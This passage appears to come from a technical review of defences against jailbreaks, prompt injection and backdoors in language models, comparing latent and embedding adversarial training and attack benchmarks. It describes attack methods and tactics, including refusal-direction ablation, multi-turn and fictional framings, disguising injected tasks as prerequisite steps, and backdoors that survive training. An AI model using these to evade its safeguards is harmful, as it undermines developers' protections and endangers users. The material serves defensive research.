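| GCG | 16.8% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 20.8% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 0% | 0% |

R2D2 reduced GCG's success rate by 96% relative to the original model, but PAIR's by only 63% and prefilling's by 74%. LAT reduced them by 96%, 86% and 90% respectively. R2D2's protection is therefore uneven, though training on strange suffixes did give the model some resistance to fluent text. R2D2 was also weaker than LAT against PAIR under the second judge, with PAIR succeeding 18.0% of the time against R2D2 and 5.0% against LAT.

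R2D2 also needs far more computation than LAT, because each training attack requires a token search. Sheshadri and colleagues found that R2D2 used 6,558 times as many forward and backward passes through the model as plain refusal training, while LAT used nine times as many. The difference in GPU time was smaller, with R2D2 using about 36 times as much as LAT. They also tried combining R2D2 with LAT, but the training was unstable.

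The added benefit of the deeper perturbations is less clear. Under the first judge, embedding training alone comes close to the full method on every attack, and for PAIR the difference is well within the variation between runs. Under the second judge, adding the deeper layers cuts PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 5.0%. Llama 3 had no version with embedding training alone, so its good results can't show how much the deeper perturbations contributed.

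### Five backdoors with unknown triggers

The backdoor experiment comes closest to repairing a failure without finding it. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models from an earlier competition, each with a trigger, a short string of characters that turns off the model's harmlessness. They fine-tuned each model with and without LAT, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one. In the main version, they used no information about the triggers.

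A separate reward model then scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. The table shows the average scores for prompts that contained the trigger.

| Backdoored model | Before training | DPO | DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 |
| 2 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 |
| 3 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 |
| 4 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 |
| Average | −9.33 | −6.28 | 1.90 |

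DPO alone left most of the damage and made the first model slightly worse, while LAT greatly improved all five models. This is good evidence that a perturbation can substitute for an undiscovered trigger, at least for backdoors of this kind.

However, the triggers may still have had some effect. The models trained with LAT scored 3.86 on average without the trigger, about two points higher than with it. The fourth model scored 3.95 without its trigger and 0.00 with it. If the two sets of scores are comparable, LAT weakened that backdoor but did not remove it.

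In a second version of the experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues added approximate triggers that a team in the competition had reconstructed. These raised the average score under the real trigger to 2.65 with LAT, but only to −4.96 with DPO alone. Even imperfect results from a search over inputs can therefore improve LAT. Compared with DPO alone, LAT lowered MMLU scores by at most one percentage point in nine of the ten comparisons and by 2.3 points in the other.

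### How much the developer has to know

Sheshadri and colleagues did not give the search the backdoors' triggers, but they gave it a target that resembled the backdoors' behavior. The target was a separate dataset of harmful replies, and the backdoors also produced harmful replies. If a backdoor instead made a coding assistant insert a subtle security hole, a search aimed at harmful chat replies might never activate the mechanism behind it. The developer would have to suspect insecure code and supply examples of it.

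Knowing the general kind of behaviour is still much easier than finding an unknown trigger. A developer could also list many kinds of bad behaviour and train against them all, but that list, like the lists of techniques in component searches, could leave out the entry that matters.

Broader targets might reduce this dependence. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes a version of LAT trained on statements from personality tests. The perturbation pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches it to keep disagreeing. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) reports that training on abstract traits makes models about as robust as ordinary LAT does, while using a thousandth of the examples. If this is right, the search doesn't need examples of the specific harm. But a model that has learned to disagree with undesirable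 statements could still carry a backdoor whose effect has little to do with personality, such as the security hole.

### Whether the machinery is gone

When a model behaves well after LAT, training may have disabled the mechanism behind a failure or only made it harder to activate. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this indirectly with unlearning, which tries to make a model forget something. They trained Zephyr 7B to forget hazardous biology. Before this training, the model correctly answered 62.5% of a set of multiple-choice questions on the subject, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

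With LAT, one unlearning method lowered the model's biology score to 25.0%, and the knowledge appeared to be gone. Sheshadri and colleagues then retrained the model up to 20 times on the same two examples, and its score rose to 43.0%. Two examples can't teach a model that much biology, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Across all the methods and subjects they tested, this brief retraining closed 59.9% of the gap to the original model with LAT and 74.7% without it, so LAT made the knowledge harder to recover but didn't erase it. They write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the idea that LAT removes the responsible circuitry.

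Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, looked at what LAT changes inside a model. Earlier research had found that whether a model refuses depends largely on a single direction $\hat{r}$ in its activations. Researchers estimate it like a steering vector, from average activations on harmful and harmless requests. An attacker with access to the model can then remove it from every activation vector $x$:

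$$x' = x - (\hat{r} \cdot x)\,\hat{r}.$$

They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the standard chat model, one with adversarial training on embeddings, and one with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer. For each, they estimated the refusal direction from 100 pairs of requests, removed it at every layer, and sent the model 520 harmful requests. The embedding-trained model still refused 38.1% of them, the standard model 20.4% and the LAT model 16.9%.

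The confidence intervals for the LAT model and the standard model overlap, and a simple test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.15, although Abbas and colleagues describe the LAT model as notably worse. The comparison with embedding training is much clearer.

LAT made refusal more concentrated, though they had expected it to spread refusal over many directions, which would make refusal harder to remove. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between activations on harmful and harmless requests in the LAT model, compared with about 54% in the standard model and 49% after embedding training.

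This concentration gives the attacker a cleaner estimate of the direction to remove. The direction from the LAT model was the most effective against all three models, and when all three were attacked with the same direction, the LAT model resisted slightly better than the others. Its poor result against its own direction may therefore be due more to the strength of that attack than to the model being less robust.

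Either way, the LAT model could still comply with many harmful requests once the refusal signal was removed, so LAT had not disabled the mechanisms that answer them. Mishra and colleagues' steering experiment, which also overcame training on perturbed activations, supports this conclusion. A user who can only send text can't directly remove the refusal signal or steer activations. But if the mechanisms are intact, some text that the training didn't anticipate might still activate them.

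### Settings chosen by hand

Even where LAT works, nobody has a reliable way to choose its settings in advance. Casper and colleagues found it less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer, and they found no principled way to choose the size of the perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues settled on four evenly spaced layers after trying alternatives, and searched for a good bound on the perturbation's size in every experiment.

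A bound that works in one place may not work in another. In the one-number example, a bound of 0.5 was enough to repair one backdoor but did nothing against the other. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses LAT as a comparison method, limits the perturbation to a length of 6.0 at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24. Activation vectors typically get longer as they pass through a network, so the same 6.0 can be a very large change early in the network and a modest one later.

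He, Lin and colleagues (2026) made some progress on the choice of layer in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They studied LAT for language models that classify text, and trained only a small correction to the activations. Corrections in late layers were generally ineffective, while those in early and middle layers worked better. Correcting only the last token also failed, because attention carries the perturbation's effects over from earlier positions.

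The same study estimates that an eight-step inner search takes about two-thirds of LAT's computation. The researchers reduced total computation per step by 29.6% on average, partly by running the search on a trimmed copy of the model, but this made the model somewhat less robust.

Sheshadri and colleagues used only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and published LAT experiments on larger ones are hard to find. Cost alone doesn't explain this, since developers already spend far more on other kinds of training. Larger models might represent concepts more cleanly, which would help the search, but they might also have more ways to produce the same behaviour, which would leave more for LAT to miss. We can't tell from the small-model results which effect would be stronger.

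### No input to show a developer

When a token search or a free-form search succeeds, the developer gets a piece of text they can run again after a fix, try on other models, and look for in user logs. They can also search the training data for clues to who planted it. LAT leaves only a changed model. Each perturbation was fitted to weights that the next training step changed, and it may not correspond to any text.

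The developer therefore can't confirm the repair. On ordinary prompts, a model behaves the same whether its backdoor is gone, has survived, has grown stronger or never existed. Casper, Sheshadri and their colleagues could tell these cases apart because they had the triggers. For a real unknown failure, the developer has to rely on how well LAT removed other backdoors, most of which were triggered by short fixed strings. A backdoor triggered by a digital signature could be much harder to disable.

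Running LAT first can also destroy evidence. If LAT weakens a backdoor enough that text searches no longer find it, the developer may never learn that somebody tampered with the training data, and the next model trained on that data will have the same backdoor. It is safer to keep a copy of the original model and run the text searches on it too.

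## Whether protection carries over from continuous attacks to text attacks

LAT and embedding training use continuous attacks, which change the numbers inside a model, but most real attackers can only send text. Developers who train this way rely on transfer of robustness, meaning that training against one form of attack also protects the model against another. Let $s_B(\theta)$ be the success rate of attacks of form $B$ against a model with weights $\theta$. If training on attacks of form $A$ changes the weights from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_A$, the share of $B$'s success that it removes is

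$$T_{A \to B} = 1 - \frac{s_B(\theta_A)}{s_B(\theta_0)}.$$

A value of 1 means the protection carries over completely, and 0 means it doesn't carry over at all. A negative value means the training made the model more vulnerable to $B$.

A value near zero suggests that the training attacks of form $A$ were a poor substitute for attacks of form $B$, but the model may instead have had too little training to resist even $A$, which a tester can check by attacking it with $A$ again. The perturbations may also have been too small, or the model may have overfitted by learning to refuse only the requests in its training set. A high value can be misleading if the model refuses every request, so the tester also has to check whether it answers harmless ones.

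### Paraphrases and perturbed embeddings, apart and together

*MIXAT* (2025) compares the two forms of training directly. The continuous form is the embedding training of Xhonneux and colleagues, usually called continuous adversarial training (CAT). The text form uses PAP, a method that rewrites a harmful request with one of 40 persuasion strategies. The researchers also combined the two in different ways. If $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of a request $x$, DualAT draws its training attacks from

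$$\mathcal{R}(x) \cup \{x + \delta : \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\},$$

so each attack is either a paraphrase or a perturbation. MixAT perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrases themselves:

$$\{x' + \delta : x' \in \mathcal{R}(x),\ \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

By default, it does this in half of the training batches and perturbs the plain request in the others.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B on 40 harmful requests. AutoDAN evolves a long jailbreak prompt that surrounds the request. The last row gives the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered.

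| Attack | Original | CAT | LAT | Paraphrases only | DualAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 45.0% | 30.0% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 0% |
| TAP | 47.5% | 47.5% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 67.5% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 2.5% |
| AutoDAN | 22.5% | 0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 47.5% | 7.5% | 0% | 52.5% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 82.5% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
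| At least one attack | 90.0% | 82.5% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 98.0% | 48.4% | 63.6% | 84.4% | 32.8% | 40.0% |

CAT removed 84% of GCG's success but none of TAP's or PAIR's. Training on paraphrases cut PAIR's success by two-thirds but left GCG slightly more successful than before. Too little training alone can't explain this pattern, because each training method clearly worked against attacks that the other failed to stop.

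CAT protected better against text attacks that leave the original request in the prompt than against those that reword it. On all four models in the main comparison, GCG, AutoDAN and the human-written jailbreaks, which keep the request, each succeeded at most 12.5% of the time, while PAP, TAP and PAIR, which reword it, each succeeded at least 25% of the time. A model that learns to refuse a request whose embeddings are slightly disturbed may still recognize it next to a strange suffix, but not in new words. This explanation is likelier than one based on the reachable set of the training attacks, because small embedding perturbations can't produce a paraphrase or add a 20-token suffix, yet CAT protected well against suffixes. LAT fits the pattern less neatly, since the human-written jailbreaks worked more often against it than TAP did.

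The researchers judge a defence by whether at least one attack succeeds. If $a_{ik}$ is 1 when attack $k$ works on request $i$ and 0 otherwise, the score over $n$ requests is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k a_{ik}.$$

They chose this measure because different attacks often succeed on different requests. No single attack in the table broke the LAT model on more than 25% of requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 40% of them. There were only 40 requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, and MixAT's lead over DualAT on this measure is five requests.

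*MIXAT* also shows how easily a tester could mistake poor training for a failure to transfer. The LAT column describes the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. When the *MIXAT* researchers trained their own version with the published code, at least one attack worked on 67.5% of requests instead of 40%. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on paraphrases alone left PAP with a 35% success rate and PAIR with 92.5%. GCG's 80% success rate against that model shows little about transfer, because the training hadn't even stopped the paraphrases. When training added perturbations to the paraphrases, at least one attack worked on only 7.5% of requests.

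Protection also depends on which version of the model the training attacks are generated against. MixAT normally generates them against the current state of the model. Generating them all against the original Llama 3 instead raised the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 25% to 52.5%, although the form of the training attacks was the same.

GCG remained MixAT's main weakness. Replacing a tenth of the training examples with GCG attacks cut GCG's success rate against Llama 3 from 22.5% to 2.5%. It also raised the training time on one GPU from under two hours to almost 13 hours.

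### Rewordings missing from the training data

Some failures need no optimized attack at all. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, cite earlier findings that a model may refuse a request but answer it when someone puts it in the past tense or translates it into a language with little training data. They argue that adversarial training misses such failures because it perturbs a small, fixed set of prompts. Ideally, training would minimize

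$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta,\, y)\Big],$$

where $q$ is the distribution of natural prompts and replies that end in harm. A better search for $\delta$ improves only the maximum inside the brackets. If the training set has no past-tense prompts, the average outside the brackets is still wrong.

Their remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates more prompts with a diffusion language model. A diffusion model can fill in missing text anywhere, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right, so the researchers give it the start of a harmful reply and have it write a prompt that could have led to that reply. They generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, keep the 16 that work best on the model they want to protect, and run CAT on those.

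Without the training, the same procedure is an attack called inpainting. The table gives success rates against Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful behaviours. Best-of-N resends a request with many random changes, such as to its capitalization. The last column also counts repeated plain requests.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
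| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

No attack except inpainting broke MixAT on more than 4% of behaviours, so without inpainting MixAT would look almost unbreakable. A small radius is unlikely to explain CAT's failure here, because Hu and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the perturbation, although the number of search steps still restricted how far it could go.

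CAT and the diffusion prompts complement each other. When a model was trained with only one of them, at least one attack still worked on 88% of behaviours. CAT failed against inpainting, and the diffusion prompts failed against best-of-N. DAT uses both and reduced the figure to 36%, though inpainting worked somewhat more often against it than against the model trained on diffusion prompts alone.

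DAT has an advantage in this test because its training prompts also come from inpainting. Neither DAT nor MixAT trained on PAIR, which succeeded 8% of the time against DAT and 3% against MixAT. On a Qwen model, PAIR succeeded 0% of the time against DAT and 2% against MixAT. So DAT clearly fixes a large weakness that MixAT leaves open, but there is little sign that it protects better against attacks that neither method trained on.

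The quality of the prompts mattered more than their number. Training on the 16 best prompts for each behaviour made the model resist inpainting 78% of the time, compared with 39% for the 16 worst, at equal compliance with harmless requests. Training on a single good prompt gave 46%. If Hu and colleagues had tried only the worst prompts, they might have concluded that training on natural text doesn't help much.

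They also prove a bound on the error from using generated prompts. Suppose the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the generated prompts differ from natural ones by an average total variation distance of at most $\tau$, which is the share of probability that must move to make the two distributions equal. Moving that share can change the average loss by at most $2M\tau$. The bound is useful only if $\tau$ is small, and they assume a value for $\tau$ without measuring it. The bound also applies only to an average over natural prompts, so a backdoor with a random 20-token trigger would contribute almost nothing to it.

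### Requests spread over a conversation

People broke models hardened by LAT before automated attacks did. In 2024, Li and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through an ordinary chat window. Up to three people separately attempted each of 240 harmful behaviours, and each person had 30 minutes per behaviour. Successful attempts on the LAT model took 17 minutes on average. The red-teamers broke that model on 75.4% of the behaviours, while six automated attacks, each limited to one message, together broke it on 10.0%.

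The other defences also did much worse against people. People broke circuit breakers on 51.7% of behaviours, compared with 8.3% for the automated attacks. For DeRTa, which trains a model to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful reply, the figures were 87.9% and 68.3%. Automated tests also didn't predict which defence people would find hardest to break. CYGNET, a commercial defence, had resisted every text attack in its developers' tests, but people broke it on 70.4% of behaviours, more often than they broke circuit breakers.

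About 92% of the successful conversations took more than one message. One tactic spreads a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. LAT perturbed the activations behind a single request, so its training may have included nothing like this. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using several messages, because the red-teamers could also adapt to each reply, change the model's temperature and hand a failed case to a colleague. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison.

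The experiment also can't measure how much of LAT's protection carried over, because it gives no human success rate for the undefended Llama 3. Some red-teamers called the LAT model stronger than most they had worked with, while one wrote that "it feels marginally more difficult to break" than ordinary Llama 3. One red-teamer reported that "Opposite Day" prompts, which rely on saying the opposite of what is meant, had often broken CYGNET but almost never worked on the LAT model. Others succeeded with fictional and educational framings.

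Automated attackers have since improved. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes systems that rephrase and refine an attack over a dialogue, and reports that they succeed much more often than single messages do. OpenAI found that GPT-Red beat human red-teamers at indirect prompt injection, but cautioned that it isn't better than people at everything. Neither result involves LAT models, but Inpainting's 94% success rate against LAT shows that breaking such a model requires neither a human attacker nor a long conversation.

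### Why perturbed embeddings can help against text

Despite these failures, CAT protects against GCG and several other text attacks that its perturbations can't express. Fu and Wang offer a mathematical explanation for a much simpler model, a transformer with a single attention layer and no softmax. Its prompt contains $N$ solved examples of a regression problem, each a pair $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, and one unsolved example. The model has to work out the missing answer from the solved ones.

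During training, the adversary moves the embedding of each solved example by up to $\epsilon$. The attack in the final test works on the inputs instead and moves the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each, in imitation of an adversarial suffix. Let $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ be the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches different directions, and let $\sigma_{\min}$ be the smallest. Up to constant factors, the model's expected squared error under attack is then at most

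$$\left(1 + \frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\right) \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4} + \text{constant}.$$

This bound rises with suffix length and falls as the training radius $\epsilon$ grows. If the embedding matrix stays the same and both $\epsilon$ and the suffix term are large, doubling $\epsilon$ makes up for a suffix 16 times as long. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) credits earlier work by Fu and colleagues with showing that training on suffixes themselves protects against suffixes quadratically longer than those in training. By that rule, doubling the length of the training suffixes would quadruple the length the model can withstand.

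Fu and Wang's proof assumes that the data follow a normal distribution, the weights start in a special arrangement, and training minimizes an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. It also assumes that the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. Real language models meet this last condition if one treats each token as a one-hot vector, but they don't meet the others. The attacker in the proof also makes small numerical changes instead of swapping tokens.

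The bound can also fall because the model's predictions shrink towards zero. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, this happens as $\epsilon$ grows if the embedding matrix stays fixed. A model that always predicts zero is perfectly robust to changes in its examples, but only because it ignores them, much as a chatbot could resist attacks by refusing every request.

In Fu and Wang's experiments on real models, CAT cut GCG's success rate against Mistral 7B from 74.6% to 7.4% and PAIR's from 56.0% to 12.2%. But it also lowered the share of ordinary tasks on which a judge preferred Mistral's answer to a reference model's from 91% to 16%.

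The measured transfer to PAIR depends heavily on the details of the experiment. In *MIXAT*, PAIR's success rate against Llama 3 8B was 67.5% before CAT and 70.0% after. In Hu and colleagues' test it fell from 30% to 13%, and in Fu and Wang's, on the slightly newer Llama 3.1, it fell from 41.8% to 5.0%. The three groups used different requests, judges and training settings, so a single experiment can't settle whether embedding training protects against reworded requests. The idea that protection depends on whether an attack keeps the original request needs a controlled test.

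The theory also suggests a way to improve CAT. The bound is lower when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on how much those values vary. On Llama 2, this reduced GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% with almost no loss of answer quality. On Llama 3.1, answer quality fell considerably and the attack results were mixed. The new version also gave less weight to the adversarial part of the loss than the CAT version it was compared with, and changing the strength of the penalty made little difference. The experiments therefore support the theory only weakly.

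### When perturbed embeddings add nothing

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried embedding attacks as a low-compute way to train Llama 3.1 8B against prompt injection. Their baseline used DPO on ordinary injections from fixed templates. For the continuous version, they inserted ten adjustable vectors into each injection, starting from the embeddings of common words like "the" and "and". They then ran a search of five or ten steps to find vectors that made the model obey the injection, and trained the model on the result.

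They tried three positions for the vectors, giving six configurations. The table shows how often injections then succeeded on SEP, a benchmark of 9,160 tasks, and the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

| Position of the vectors | Success, 5 steps | Success, 10 steps | MMLU-Pro, 5 steps | MMLU-Pro, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 7.0% | 4.4% | 45.3% | 40.4% |
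| Between sentences | 3.3% | 2.2% | 45.2% | 25.9% |
| End of the injection | 4.4% | 2.2% | 46.7% | 38.9% |

Injections succeeded 98.1% of the time against the undefended model, so all six configurations gave strong protection. But the baseline did better than any of them, with an injection success rate of 1.8% and an MMLU-Pro score of 46.7%. The continuous versions also contained the written injections, which may have provided most of their protection. Longer searches lowered the injection success rate in all three positions, so an even longer search might have matched the baseline's rate, but it would probably have further reduced the model's abilities.

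This is a poor test of what embedding attacks can add, because the benchmark injections also came from fixed templates. The baseline had already stopped almost all of them, so the perturbations could improve on it by at most 1.8 percentage points. The same baseline failed 89.1% of the time against a genetic search that could adapt its injections. That left far more room for improvement, but Chen and colleagues don't report how the continuous versions did against that search.

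They got much better protection by improving the text attacks. For each training example, they ran PAIR for 240 attempts against the current model and trained on the best injection it found. The genetic search's success rate fell from 89.1% to 29.2%. They then replaced DPO's loss, which compares the model with its undefended version on the same injected input. The undefended model tends to obey injections, so this comparison holds training back. SecPO compares the model with what the undefended version would do if the injection weren't there:

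$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x')}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x')}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $x$ is the clean input, $x'$ is the same input with an injection, $y^+$ is the reply that ignores the injection and $y^-$ is the one that obeys it. $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities under the trained and undefended models, and $\beta$ is a constant. The new loss reduced the genetic search's success rate further, to 12.3%. An unsuitable loss can therefore also make protection appear not to transfer, even when the training attacks are good.

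Embedding perturbations are most useful when text training leaves a model vulnerable to small disturbances, such as the random changes made by best-of-N in Hu and colleagues' experiment. When text training already stops the attacks, as it did on SEP, the perturbations can waste computation and damage the model. Text training can also be wasted if the prompts are weak or mostly repeat strategies the model already resists, as PIPETTE's comparison of attackers suggested.

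Training on text injections sometimes protects a model against very different attacks. GCG succeeded only 5.8% of the time against the Llama model trained with SecPO, although the optimized injections in its training were all fluent text written by PAIR. The researchers also trained Qwen3.6-27B, which can read images, on those injections. An adaptive attack that writes instructions onto images failed on all three of its goals against this model, even with 1,600 attempts per case. The same attack succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against a version trained with DPO on ordinary injections.

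Text injections written against one model can be reused to train another, which is a practical advantage over embedding attacks because every model has its own embedding space. Without a new search, training the much larger Qwen model using SecPO on injections written against the 8-billion-parameter Llama model reduced the genetic search's success rate to 13.3%, compared with 93.7% after DPO on ordinary injections.

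## Comparing attack methods on the same targets

Researchers often report very different success rates for the same attack on the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues measured a 16.8% success rate for GCG against Llama 2 7B, while Mura and colleagues measured 32.7% and Lian and colleagues measured 46.25%. These groups used different requests, judges and settings, so a new method that scores 40% in its own paper could be better or worse than GCG. A tester has to run two methods under the same conditions to rank them. The tester also has to compare which requests each method succeeded on to learn whether one finds failures that the other misses.

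### What a fair comparison holds fixed

*HarmBench* (2024) was an early attempt to compare attacks under common conditions. It tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, using the same set of requests and the same judge throughout. It found no attack that worked well against every model and no defence that stopped every attack.

A fair comparison gives every attack method the same target, requests, judge, compute and access to the model. The target includes its system prompt and any filters around it. The requests should be new to every attacker. On the 41 scenarios of IPI Arena, PIMiner broke 16, CtH 15 and AutoPI 14, but PIMiner had built its library of strategies on 20 of them. On the other 21, AutoPI moved from last to first, breaking 10 to PIMiner's 9 and CtH's 8, though these gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

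Some scenarios may be impossible to break because the target can't do the attacker's task. Damianakis and Psounis estimated the resulting ceiling on attack success by giving the target each injected task as an ordinary user request and checking whether it completed the task at least once in 50 runs.

The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) extended the earlier study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, adding Fable 5.1 and using five judges instead of three. A fast scorer flagged apparent successes during each attack. The five judge models, each from a different company, then rechecked them, and a jailbreak counted only if at least four judges confirmed it.

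On Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 54.4% of the successes the scorer flagged for TAP, but only 15.5% of those it flagged for PAIR. The confirmed success rates were 8.52% for TAP and 7.66% for PAIR, which implies that the scorer flagged about 16% of TAP's attempts and 49% of PAIR's. PAIR's success rate was therefore about three times TAP's according to the scorer, but slightly lower than TAP's according to the panel.

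A better judge at the end can't fully correct this, because PAIR stops when the scorer reports a success. About 1,800 false alarms ended searches that might otherwise have found real jailbreaks. The panel members also disagreed. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged 20.0% of the flagged replies harmful, while GPT-6 Astra Pro judged 66.5% harmful.

Compute is hard to equalize because what counts as one attempt varies widely between methods. In Franco's settings, PAIR sent up to 96 messages per request (12 rounds in each of 8 parallel conversations), while the persuasion attack PAP reworded the request once. Training before the attack also takes compute. CtH broke 42.6% of AgentDojo scenarios on its first attempt, compared with 10.4% for AutoPI's seed, but Damianakis and Psounis estimate that training CtH would take about 78 GPU-hours on their machines.

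Attacks that search over the same kind of text may still have different access to the target. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes two attacks that search over natural language. One uses the target's probability scores, while the other, a version of TAP, uses only the target's replies. If the first did better, the extra information might be the reason.

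The number of attacker turns also has to match. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, kept the scenarios, attackers, defending models and scoring the same and varied how many of the attacker's turns counted. When only the first turn counted, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco report by Conley and Chang (2026), found that pairing single-turn and multi-turn tests ranked models differently from either kind of test alone.

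### What two success rates reveal about overlap

Suppose method A breaks a share $a$ of the requests and method B breaks a share $b$ of the same requests. The share $o$ that both methods break must satisfy

$$\max(0,\ a + b - 1) \;\le\; o \;\le\; \min(a, b).$$

If attack A breaks 40 of 100 requests and attack B breaks 30 of the same 100, B may have found anywhere from 0 to 30 failures that A missed. Together they break between 40 and 70. A's higher rate means only that A broke at least 10 requests that B didn't.

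The *MIXAT* experiments compared GCG, a token search, with five attacks that write or reuse ordinary text, and each kind found failures that the other missed. Against the Llama 3 model trained only on paraphrases, GCG broke 21 of 40 requests and all six attacks together broke 28, so the text attacks broke seven that GCG missed. Against the model trained with MixAT, the six attacks together broke 10 requests. TAP and PAIR broke one each and the other three text attacks broke none, so at least eight of the 10 broke only under GCG.

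Some of the difference between two methods may be luck. If a method has a 50% chance of breaking each request in each run, two runs of it will each break about half the requests, but only about a quarter of all requests will be broken in both. A tester who thought the runs came from different methods might conclude that the methods complement each other. To avoid this mistake, the tester should run each method several times and check whether runs of different methods overlap less than runs of the same method.

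Overlap also depends on whether the tester counts broken scenarios or successful techniques. On AgentDojo, AutoPI's two strategies together broke 670 of the 949 scenarios, about 23 more than reworking the seed did alone. Together they succeeded with 32 techniques, one more than the full sweep did alone. A tester could almost do without the sweep if the goal is to break as many scenarios as possible, or without the seed strategy if the goal is varied attacks.

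Few researchers publish this kind of count, but Anthropic did when it compared Anvil with human testers. The two had 30 of 54 groups of strategies in common.

### An attack chosen for each defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences using four families of method:

- The gradient attack estimates useful changes in the embedding space and converts them back to tokens.
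- The reinforcement-learning attack trains a language model on the results of its own attempts.
- The search attack is a genetic algorithm in which a language model suggests the changes.
- The human attack was an online competition with more than 500 participants.

The first is a token search and the next two are free-form searches, while people write freely without a program choosing their candidates.

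The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The results for three prompting-based defences show where Nasr and colleagues used each family of attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Automated attacks | Human attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text with special delimiters | Search: above 95% | 265 successful attacks |
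| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search: above 95% | 178 successful attacks |
| RPO | Adds an optimized prompt that discourages harmful replies | Reinforcement learning: 98%; gradient: 96% | None reported |

Fixed attacks from AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences. The search got past Prompt Sandwiching by presenting the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't prevent this, because the agent treats the malicious task as part of that request.

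These results don't show which family is strongest. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and followed each defence's original test procedure. A high success rate for the search attack therefore partly reflects where they chose to use it. Among the three prompting defences, only RPO has a gradient result, so the table can't show how the gradient attack would have done against Spotlighting. They wanted to show that the defences fail, which takes only one successful family, and they say they didn't set out to rank defences or test every attack on each one.

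RPO allows a direct comparison between a token search and a free-form search. If both attacks used the same HarmBench requests, success rates of 98% and 96% mean that at least 94% of the requests were broken by both. But the two attacks may have used very different inputs. One successful reinforcement-learning attack presented the request as research for a spy story, which a gradient search over a short row of tokens would be very unlikely to write. Training a model on that prompt might leave it just as vulnerable to the gradient attack's strings.

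It is also hard to tell what the human attackers added. According to Nasr and colleagues, people succeeded in every scenario of one comparison, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. People therefore found failures that a fixed list missed, but an adaptive search might have found them too. The adaptive search also broke Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching in more than 95% of cases. The 265 and 178 successful human attacks may include many copies of the same trick. Five hundred people also have very different resources from one genetic algorithm, so even if only people found certain attacks, the reason could be more effort rather than a human talent for writing them.

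### Fixed disguises against adaptive search

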